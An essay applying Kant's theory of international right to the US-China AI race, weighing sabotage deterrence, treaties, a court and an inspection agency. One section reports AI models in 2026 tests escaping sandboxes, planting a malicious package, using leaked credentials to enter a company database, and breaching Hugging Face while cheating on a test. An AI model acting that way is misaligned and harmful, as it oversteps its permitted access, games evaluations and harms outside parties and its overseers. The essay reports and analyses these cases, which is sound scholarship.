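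Varden (2021), in *International and Cosmopolitan Political Obligations*, argues for a stronger authority. She shares Ripstein's view of why individuals need a state, but holds that justice between states is impossible in principle without an international and cosmopolitan authority, even if all of them are just internally. States' duty to submit to this authority, she argues, does not depend on their consent. On her view, one state may rightfully coerce another only if the authority authorises it. In earlier work she gave the authority a republican constitution with three powers but denied that it could ever have a permanent monopoly on coercion. Mikalsen finds this puzzling, because a body without coercive powers has no executive. The two claims are consistent if states keep their armies and the authority decides when they may use them. In the dispute over the pass, the congress would then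 declare that North had to leave and also ask East and West to help South, and they would act on its decision rather than their own.

Her authority is cosmopolitan as well as international because states also deal with individuals who are not their citizens. Suppose a woman from a collapsed country reaches South's border. If territory is like a body, South may decide whom to let in, much as Anna decides who may touch her. But Kant says a state may not turn a stranger away if that would destroy him (8:358). South has to judge whether turning the woman away would destroy her, so it judges its own case against a person with no government to speak for her. A court that hears only disputes between states cannot help her.

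### Peace as the limit on war

A court without police leaves states with their armies, so Ripstein has to explain how states may use them, which he does in *Kant and the Law of War* (2021). According to the University of Toronto's description, the book begins from the difference between governing human affairs through words and governing them through force. Ripstein bases his standard for starting a war, fighting it and judging its results on the wrongness of a condition in which force decides.

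North may therefore defend itself, but it may not fight for its 600,000 thalers, because winning would not show what the harvest clause means. If it has to fight, it must fight in ways that leave a future peace possible. Kant bans the use of poisoners and assassins for this reason, and he also forbids inciting the enemy's subjects to treason (8:346). These limits bind the defender as strictly as the attacker, since the two will still be neighbours after the war.

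Peace also limits what states may do about the past. Kant says that a peace treaty wipes out all existing causes of a future war, even those the parties have not yet thought of (8:343–344). Forst, in *Might and Right*, sees a paradox in Ripstein's use of this idea. Peace is supposed to overcome the practice of might making right, but the principle of peace seems to require people to accept that might made right in the past. If North conquered a valley from South two generations ago and a treaty confirmed the conquest, the valley is now part of North's body, and South would be the aggressor if it tried to take it back. Forst thinks the basic principle should be freedom, and he invites Ripstein to move beyond Kant and question the paradox instead of affirming it.

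In Ripstein's defence, if old conquests were grounds for new wars, hardly any border in Europe would be safe, and states would again settle disputes by force. This shows that South may not invade, but not that North has nothing to answer for or that the people of the valley should have no say in where they belong. The congress could hear a claim about the valley even though nobody may go to war over it, and such cases might be among the most useful it heard.

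### Actual states and the idea of a state

*Ripstein and International Right* mainly objects that governments have often used their armies for conquest, not just defence. It argues that all existing states are at best partly despotic and at worst barbaric, so their neighbours have reason to fear them. The post adds that Ripstein does not consider *Theory and Practice*, where Kant calls for public laws backed by power (8:312), and suggests that this older text may suit a world in which states are not yet proper republics. Ripstein could set the passage aside as an early view, but in 1797 Kant still made conclusive rights depend on a universal union of states (*Doctrine of Right*, §61).

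If the suggestion is right, a court is enough for perfect republics, and imperfect states need something stronger. Kleingeld proposes the reverse, with a league for imperfect states and enforceable laws for republics. Both views have some merit, because imperfect states need enforcement most but are also the ones that nobody could safely trust with it.

A more general criticism of Ripstein, Mikalsen, and Capps and Rivers is that they confuse existing states with Kant's idea of public law. Kant speaks of the "state in idea", which serves as a norm for actual states (6:313). By definition, that state uses force only for public ends. But South cannot infer anything about North from this definition, because a single family or a few arms manufacturers may be running North's government. Mikalsen acknowledges that he is describing ideal conditions, but he does not require the members of his league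 to be republics, so the league would include states that his argument does not cover.

Kant does give actual states some of the authority that belongs to the idea of a state. His bans on revolution and on partitioning a defeated country protect flawed states too, which supports Ripstein's view that outsiders must respect them. But these bans give outsiders no reason to rely on such a state's good conduct. South may have a duty to a despotic North not to invade it, and still have good reason to want someone who can make North obey a verdict.

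Ripstein could still object that a world executive's officials would be no better than those of existing states. If North's government is partly despotic, a world government that included North's ministers probably would be too, and South would have no allies outside it. This is a good reason to be wary of giving the court an army to enforce its rulings. But it depends on how governments tend to behave, and Ripstein claimed that Kant's case against a world state does not rely on reasons of that kind.

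## Whether an unregulated AI race is a lawless condition

Kleingeld, Byrd and Hruschka, and Ripstein disagree about what North and South should enter, but they agree that states in a lawless condition have a duty to leave it. Companies in the United States and China are now competing to be first with more powerful AI, and the two countries share no rules or referee. Kant's duty covers this competition if four premises hold:

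1. AI development in one state can constrain people in other states.
2. No common law or judge governs this development, and no state has assurance that the others will match its restraint.
3. Where people can constrain one another without a common law, a judge or assurance, they are in a lawless condition in Kant's sense.
4. States in such a condition with others they cannot avoid have a duty to leave it.

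No philosopher seems to have published this argument. *Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) applies Kantian ethics to the European Union's AI Act and a United Nations report on governing AI, but it does not discuss relations between rival states. Some advocates of a universal peace treaty to reduce the danger from superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task) take the goal of perpetual peace from Kant. The four-step argument and the comparisons between Kant and present-day strategists are inferences from his texts.

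### The race in late 2026

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two governments. The US government has also chosen not to regulate its own companies. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to block state laws that conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In June President Donald Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release, but they may decline. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, but its rules don't bind American companies.

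The competition is also military. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute, which studies peace at the University of Notre Dame. The institute doubts that an unfettered race will make anyone safer.

The two countries have very unequal computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 19,000 in the middle of 2025. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 comparison. The shortage starts with the chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would be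 only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Experts also disagree about what makes the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which states do not know how close their rivals are, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the problem is speed, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kant's greatest concern was instead that nobody has the authority to settle a dispute between the competitors.

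### Whether training a model at home constrains anyone abroad

People already use AI against foreigners. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its Claude models, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers worked for one country and the model came from another, so the victims' security depended on choices made in both.

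This shows that the use of AI can constrain people abroad, but the first premise is about development. A company in North that trains a model on its own computers has not touched anyone in South. If a state's territory is like its body, as Ripstein holds, North has stayed within its own. But North's standing army also trains at home, and Kant still counts it as a threat. The test is whether the project gives North a power over South that South cannot counter.

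Some Americans who want their country to win the race describe such a power as the purpose of winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". If they are right, people in South would be like the well-fed slave with a kind master. North might never harm them, but their safety would depend on its choice.

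James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear state, because the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker could never test its plan in advance. His argument only partly limits the first premise, because most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon also expects AI to help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would put people everywhere at risk.

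Most AI development gives nobody power over foreigners. A model that reads X-rays in North's hospitals does not constrain anyone in South, so the first premise is true only of some projects, and somebody has to decide which. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to recognise because it would need the very largest data centers. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Suppose North says its new model is for designing medicines, and South says it could just as easily design pathogens. As with the dam on the river, both may be sincere, and neither has the standing to decide for the other. The objection that training is a domestic matter is sometimes correct, but no one has the authority to settle disputes between states about when it is.

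### Escapes, accidents and choices

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September assessment covers four such incidents. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

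Meta also blamed an error in the setup, this time by a testing company called Irregular, according to a CNN report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI's agent instead reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test.

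These incidents raise a difficulty for the first premise, because Kant's external freedom is independence from another person's *choice*. A rockslide that blocks a road limits what travellers can do, but it does not subject them to anyone's choice. If Claude is not a person in Kant's sense, and no employee wanted it to attack the security company, then the attack looks more like a rockslide than a wrong. Similarly, if an AI escaped everyone's control, the resulting catastrophe would not be anyone's act.

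But people had made choices before the models acted. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it builds into its products, which is normal in such tests, and relied on a partner's assurance that the network was closed. Kant says that a person can be held responsible for the bad results of a wrongful action (6:228), so the testers' responsibility depends on whether they took too little care. Within a state, the law sets how much care people owe one another, and courts apply it. Nobody has set a standard of care between states for testing AI, so each government judges its own laboratories by whatever standard it prefers.

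The companies' accounts show how hard it is to tell an accident from something worse. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, though no law required it to, but it chose the investigator itself. Suppose a model from a laboratory in South entered the control system of North's largest power station, and South called it a testing error. North would have to decide for itself whether to believe this, and South what it owed. The accident objection therefore fails in most realistic cases, although it would hold for an escape that no reasonable care could have prevented.

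### Whether law already governs the competitors

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI. Their main ground is the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. The principle is that states should not postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Scientists disagree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but few put it at zero. Druzin and colleagues combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law and conclude that states must act now.

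If they are right, the competitors do have a common law, and the second premise is too strong as it stands. But the obligation leaves each state to decide what precaution requires. North could say that it requires a pause, and South could say that the safest course is for South to get there first because it is the most careful country. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so neither has to let the court rule on such a question, and each has a veto in the UN Security Council. Druzin and colleagues concede that no framework for this threat yet exists. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which they call the first binding treaty on AI's risks, does not directly address extinction and excludes national defence.

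Most other international cooperation on AI consists of soft law, meaning commitments that are not legally binding. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only a few states take part continuously in the most important collaborations, and states have the final say over the agenda, the negotiations and how they implement the results. Kant would have recognised this situation, since governments cited the treatises of Grotius and Vattel but nobody enforced them. The second premise should therefore be that whatever common law exists gives the competitors no assurance and has no judge they must obey.

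Another objection is that the competitors are companies, while Kant was writing about states. This is a good objection when applied to the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are subject to the same Congress and federal courts, and if Congress passed a statute on AI, both would have to obey it. An unregulated industry in a country with a working legislature is in a civil condition, even if the legislature is unwise not to act. Ferguson's race among companies is therefore lawless only where it crosses a border, as between an American company and a Chinese one.

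The fact that AI companies are private does not excuse their governments. A government that could regulate its laboratories and decides not to has also decided how much risk people abroad must bear. Similarly, if one state let a private army train on its border, its neighbor would not care that the soldiers were privately employed.

### Whether the race has to be a race

Some people deny that there is a race. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman observed that the dominant view in American politics favored keeping a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in January 2026 that leading figures in Chinese AI put their chance of overtaking American laboratories within three to five years below 20 percent. Given the gap in chips as well, one might conclude that the United States is racing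 mostly against itself.

Kant's argument applies even if the AI race is not close, or there is no race. Two countries with no common law over them are in a lawless condition even if their border has been quiet for a century. If only one of them had a powerful AI, the other would depend more on its neighbor's choices than if both had one. A large American lead in AI therefore worsens this inequality, even though it reduces the danger that comes from haste.

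This reply also shows that the third premise needs a qualification. The United States and China were already in a lawless condition before either had significant AI, so the AI race is part of that condition, though it can make it more dangerous, as North's and South's recruiting did. An AI treaty would not end the lawless condition between them, since they would still have no judge for disputes over territory or trade. But Byrd and Hruschka thought states could have a trade court before any other court, and by the same reasoning states could leave the lawless condition with respect to AI first.

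The fourth premise depends on Kant's general theory, which some philosophers reject. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that Kant never established a duty to leave. They consider provisional ownership logically impossible, so it cannot generate a duty to submit to a state. This objection is serious for the argument about Anna's field but matters less for AI, because the people at risk could lose their lives and independence as well as their possessions. Pallikkathayil's argument relies on rights over the body, so it would support the premise even if Slenzok and Trzcionka were right about property.

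### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If nobody governs the competitors, fear may still restrain them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fact as Kant, that no central authority stands over states. They reason that a state should fear a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would put other states at the rival's mercy. They therefore expect each great power to sabotage any project it finds threatening enough, and to expect the same from the others. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

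Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's laboratory, and might then secretly corrupt training runs, perhaps through planted or blackmailed employees. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centers and their power supply, then missile strikes, and in the worst case attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They want states to tell each other in advance what would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections so that facilities that only run services such as chatbots are not attacked by mistake.

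This resembles the right of prevention in §56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, which a state acquires when its neighbour starts to arm. Both leave each state to judge for itself when a threat is serious enough. Nobody has published a comparison of the two, but Kant's texts suggest important differences.

In §57 Kant forbids a state to use its subjects as spies, and in *Toward Perpetual Peace* he explains that spying cannot be confined to wartime and would carry over into peace (8:346–347). His ban on inciting the enemy's subjects to treason would probably cover blackmailing an engineer. He would therefore rule out the quiet measures at the bottom of the ladder and leave the open attacks further up, which Hendrycks and colleagues most want to avoid. This result is uncomfortable, but secret sabotage would make it hard for two countries to trust each other enough to found a court. Training runs often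 fail for no obvious cause, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides sabotage. It would also leave North's engineers wondering after every failed run whether South was responsible.

The threat of sabotage does better on Kant's test of publicity than an alliance against a rising power, because the threat deters only if everybody knows about it. But passing the test does not make the threat just. A country without good enough hackers or missiles gets no protection of its own from the arrangement, though it would suffer from an escaped AI as much as anyone.

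The arrangement also depends heavily on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a state may strike because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. He adds that a covert attack may be hard to trace, which makes retaliation a less reliable deterrent. If South thinks North's project is six months from success, and North knows it is six years away, there is no one to correct South before it strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary and hope it will give states a reason to accept verification. Kant could have endorsed that hope, but he would have called the standoff a balance of power.

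### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that cares only about its own survival should not race. They grant the two assumptions that motivate the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions imply three dangers. If the advantage would be decisive, a rival with nuclear weapons has reason to attack before the project is finished. If a system can defeat every army on earth, losing control of it would be disastrous for its makers too, and a decisive lead is most likely to come from progress so fast that nobody has time to develop controls. Even if the makers keep control, a few officials or executives would hold more power than the rest of their country, so an American project to protect liberal democracy from China could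 end it at home.

Kant linked justice inside a state to its relations with other states, so he would have recognised this last danger. A republic that won the race could lose its own separation of powers, and its citizens would then be subject to one group's choice, even if that group governed mildly.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. It is often described instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose North thinks South will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to North, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. North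 could rationally hold back even if it thought South was probably cheating, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not need to be perfect.

This conclusion depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9.5 instead of 2, North would have to be more than two-thirds sure that South would hold back before it did the same. People who want to race usually think winning alone would be very good, so they would dispute this number first. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state does race. It believes its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, but that if it stops, its rival has a 20 percent chance of building one, which it considers just as bad.

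Their argument shows that an agreement could be in both states' interest, which makes it much easier to reach, but not that an agreement kept only out of interest would end the lawless condition. They doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, because no state would want to break it while the others kept it. But North and South could both want a treaty against superintelligence and still disagree about whether South's new model for designing medicines violates it. Like Anna and Bruno, they would need somebody to decide which of them is right.

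### What one state must do when its rival refuses

Suppose North and South are each trying to build superintelligence, and North is about a year ahead. North proposes inspections and a court whose rulings would bind both. South refuses and keeps building. None of Kant's interpreters has discussed such a case, so we can only infer what he would require of North.

Kant would not require North to abandon its project and wait. Nobody in the state of nature has to show restraint that others refuse to show. Rainer Schäfer, a Kant scholar interviewed by the University of Bonn (2024), says that peace as Kant conceives it does not require complete unilateral disarmament, because states that obviously cannot defend themselves are easy targets in a warlike world.

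North does have to want to leave, and it can show this by what it offers. If the proposed treaty would freeze both projects where they stand, North would keep its lead for good, and South could reasonably call the offer an attempt to win the race by treaty. A better offer would let South's inspectors into North's laboratories first and bind North to verdicts against itself. Some duties also apply to North immediately, whatever South does. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* treats Kant's preliminary articles as the first steps states must take to leave the state of nature. Kant lets states postpone some of these articles, but not the bans on treaties with secret reservations and on methods of fighting that destroy trust (8:347). North therefore may not sign an agreement it plans to break, and may not bribe South's engineers to ruin their own models.

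North's lead lets it show some restraint at little risk. If it is a year ahead, it can stop for three months and open its data centers to inspectors without letting South overtake it. If South still refuses to show restraint, North has lost three months, and South finds it harder to claim that it is only reacting to North. The further ahead a state is, the weaker its excuse for not taking the first step, since a short pause does not put it in anyone's power. A state that was behind or only a week ahead could not safely do this, and Kant's principle would not require it.

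Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related result from self-interest alone. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. When the states are nearly equal and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. But a state that is well ahead and fears catastrophe enough may pause even if the other keeps racing, because it will probably win anyway. In a simplified case where a state would certainly win by racing and would get nothing by pausing, racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the badness of a catastrophe, counting a safe win as 1. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile once the state considers a catastrophe about 5.7 times as bad as a win is good.

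If North's ministers put that number at 2, this calculation favors racing. They would still have Kant's duty to seek a common law, because that duty does not depend on how frightened anyone is. But it is largely a duty to try, so if a rival refuses every proposal, North might be able to race without violating it.

North is also limited by what it owes other states, because South's refusal excuses it only towards South. Suppose that East and West have no AI projects and no means of starting one. An escaped superintelligence would endanger their people as much as North's own. North can argue that it owes South no restraint because South shows none, but that argument doesn't apply to East and West, which are not racing and pose no such threat to North. At the least, North owes them a say in how much risk it takes, and perhaps a limit on that risk that they can check. Roussel and colleagues call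 the cost of uncontrolled AI a public cost because it falls on rivals and bystanders as well as the developer, but their model includes only two states and no bystanders.

North's own citizens are also entitled to be asked whether to race. Kant requires their consent to each war, and a race to superintelligence could harm them as much as a war. Katzke and Futerman expect that such a race would have to be fast and secret. In a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A government that raced in secret against the wishes of most voters could not claim that its rival had forced the decision on its people, because it would never have asked them.

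Finally, North might try to justify racing by promising that, once it wins, it will use its superintelligence to disarm everybody and found a just world order. But one power that had disarmed all the others would be very close to the universal monarchy that Kant thought worse than the state of war. North could answer that it would submit to a world court after winning, but by then nobody would be strong enough to make it keep that promise. If North is willing to accept a judge, it has to do so before it wins, while South can still refuse its terms.

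## Which institution would fulfil the duty for AI

If North and South ought to end the lawlessness of their AI race, they need to know what to replace it with. Seven arrangements exist or have advocates, ranging from threats of sabotage to the dominance of one state. They differ in who makes the rules, who judges disputes, who enforces the judgments, how states enter and how they leave. Kleingeld, Byrd and Hruschka, and Ripstein did not write about AI, so all their verdicts here are inferred from their views on states in general.

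Suppose again that North is a year ahead of South, and that North suspects South's new model for designing medicines could also design pathogens. A third country, West, has no AI laboratory, but it has cheap electricity, rents data centers to foreign companies and refuses to sign any agreement.

### Threats of sabotage

In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction, each state sets its own limits, decides whether a rival has crossed them, and enforces them with its own hackers or missiles. A state enters the standoff by owning a data center that another state fears, and leaves by giving it up. If one state thinks a rival is training its model on rented computers in a third state, it may attack those too, and the third state can do little about it.

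On all three readings, this would be a state of nature. For Ripstein, corrupting a training run inside South is an attack on South unless the model already wrongs North, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it does. Byrd and Hruschka think a state may use force to bring another under a common court, so they might accept a threat of sabotage that lasted only until South accepted a judge. They could not defend a threat meant to keep South a year behind.

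### The UN's dialogue and the US-China talks

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, and the next session is in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue makes no binding rules and hears no disputes, so it has nothing to enforce, and attendance is voluntary. Governments did not share a starting point. The European Union wanted AI governance based on human rights, but the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its joint statement. Governments said very little in their statements about where states could prevent AI from threatening peace. Access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

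A scientific panel of 40 independent experts also presented a report there, which Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says took three months to complete. A panel that both rivals trusted could correct mistaken beliefs about how fast AI is advancing and so make a panicked attack less likely. But its members could not tell South how close North's project was to success unless they could enter North's laboratory.

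The United States and China also held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. If a model from South got into the control system of North's largest power station, South could use such a channel to warn North at once, but North would still have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. Two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

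In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions of the agreement by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other the rule covers only major military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the rule under the first description but perhaps not the second. If the two governments disagreed about such a case, they would have no judge to settle it. Trump also opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

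Kleingeld would probably see these contacts as useful preparation for a league, but her league also offers arbitration, which neither the Dialogue nor the bilateral talks provide. Ripstein would object that they include no court that could give a verdict, and Byrd and Hruschka would say that every right remains provisional. Despite these contacts, West could give a speech in New York about fair access to technology and continue renting out its data centers.

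### Thirteen years in Geneva

A voluntary assembly can also try to make rules, as the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have tried to do for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and the states have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

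The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). "Diplomats are very slow," said the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations.

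The Geneva talks are a fair test of whether a voluntary congress can make law, and the result is poor. The states with the most advanced weapons had the least reason to hurry, and each had a veto. The talks do not test the congress Kant described in 1797, which was mainly a place to bring complaints, because nobody went to Geneva to get a ruling on a particular drone strike.

Kleingeld could also point out that the hundred willing states don't have to wait for the others. In 1997, governments frustrated with this convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it, which most countries have since joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. This route works less well for AI, because a hundred countries without advanced laboratories could ban superintelligence among themselves and the race would go on. They could still refuse to host the racers' data centers, which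 would matter if West were among them.

### A treaty with inspections and a right to leave

Under an ordinary arms control treaty, governments negotiate the rules, inspectors report what they find, and each government decides how to respond. States join by ratifying the treaty and can usually leave after giving notice.

John Draper and Elias Carayannis propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty that would end existing wars and commit states not to start new ones. They take its goal of perpetual peace from Kant. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, argues that superintelligence would be especially dangerous in a world where war is still normal. A state might use it to conquer the others, or the superintelligence might go to war on its own, and the first danger can lead to the second.

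Of the proposals for AI, this is the nearest to Kant's league, whose purpose was also to end all wars for good. It shares the weakness Gentz saw in the league, that a free treaty lasts only while nobody wants to break it. The UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, and states still fight. A promise of peace would not prevent North from training superintelligence at home or losing control of it. But if states believed one another's promises, the treaty would remove one reason for racing, the fear that a rival will use its lead to attack. They would be more likely to believe those promises if they could inspect one another's data centers.

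*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban superintelligence and create an international agency to verify the ban. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. States would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and require advance reports of runs above 10²². They would keep every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (around $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility that inspectors can visit.

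The drafters count chips as well as training runs because a larger number of chips can complete a run much faster. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, would take about three and a half hours.

These limits avoid many disputes, because North and South can measure how much computing went into a model even when they disagree about whether it is for medicines or pathogens. Similarly, Anna and Bruno would quarrel less under a rule that gives the first holder the land they ploughed than under one that merely requires taking control. But a fixed limit soon becomes outdated, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. Someone has to lower it, and if that takes a new treaty each time, North and South will have to negotiate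 again as they did in Geneva.

The right to leave is another difficulty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that a notice it had given and then suspended in 1993 had already used up all but one day of the period. It tested a bomb in 2006. The proposed superintelligence treaty would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. This would make leaving less dangerous for the others, but it would also make joining less attractive to South. South could keep its chips by never signing, though it might then face an embargo or an attack.

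Kleingeld would probably accept such a treaty as a league limited to one subject, provided each people joined freely. Ripstein could accept the commitments but would ask who interprets them. Byrd and Hruschka would see it as at most a stage on the way to common laws, and West would remain outside it, so companies that dislike inspections could move their work there.

### A court

A court for AI would apply rules that states had already agreed on. It would not write the rules or have police, and states would accept its jurisdiction by consent, which they could withdraw. Ripstein's reading supports this institution more directly than any other.

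Today's two rivals, the United States and China, have each rejected an international verdict. The International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and for mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case and did not comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the award void.

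Ripstein's court needs no police in the dispute over the mountain pass, because a verdict for South lets its army drive out North's garrison as an act of defence. But if the court ruled that South's model was a forbidden superintelligence project, North could stop it only by acting inside South, where the computers are. For this to count as defence, Ripstein would have to say that the project itself wrongs North, as a dam might wrong a country downstream. The court would then decide when sabotage is rightful, which is much better than North deciding alone.

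The court could also find that the model was only for medicines, and North would then have to leave it alone, whatever its generals believed. The court would therefore give South some protection against an attack based on a mistake, which it lacks in the standoff, but only if North cared enough about being in the right to obey the ruling.

Kleingeld would approve of the court as part of a league, but her goal would remain a federation with enforceable laws. Byrd and Hruschka would say that a court cannot make rights conclusive without a common legislature and enforcement. They might still welcome it as a beginning, since they think a trade court could come first. West has not consented to the court, so nobody could bring a case against it there.

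### An agency with binding rules

The draft treaty's International Superintelligence Agency would have much more power than a court. A conference of all members, where each has one vote, would set its general policy. An executive council of 15 would approve inspections, decide disputes and rule on changes to the technical limits. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto.

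The director-general could change some limits alone for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and the council would then decide whether to keep the change. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, it would vote. Ten members would make a quorum, so with ten present, six votes could lower the computing limit for every member state. Changing the treaty itself would require all the members to agree.

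This answers the complaint about Geneva. If a new algorithm made the old limit unsafe, the agency could lower it the same day. If North asked to inspect the computers that trained South's medicine model and eight of the 15 council members agreed, South would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If they found a violation, the council could call for sanctions or order South to give up hardware.

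Byrd and Hruschka would probably consider this the closest to a juridical condition, but they would object to giving one council the power to help make the rules, judge whether a state had broken them, and recommend the response. Kant thought an authority that both makes and enforces the laws is despotic even if it governs well. Moving disputes to a separate court would remove much of this objection without making the agency slower to change its limits.

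Kleingeld could accept the agency as a small federation if peoples entered it through democratic decisions. But the agency would resemble her final goal more than her first step, so she would worry about representatives of despotic members voting on limits that bind republics. Ripstein would ask why states need a common legislature. The best answer is that improvements in algorithms change what any limit means in practice every few months, and a court left to update the limit would be making law anyway.

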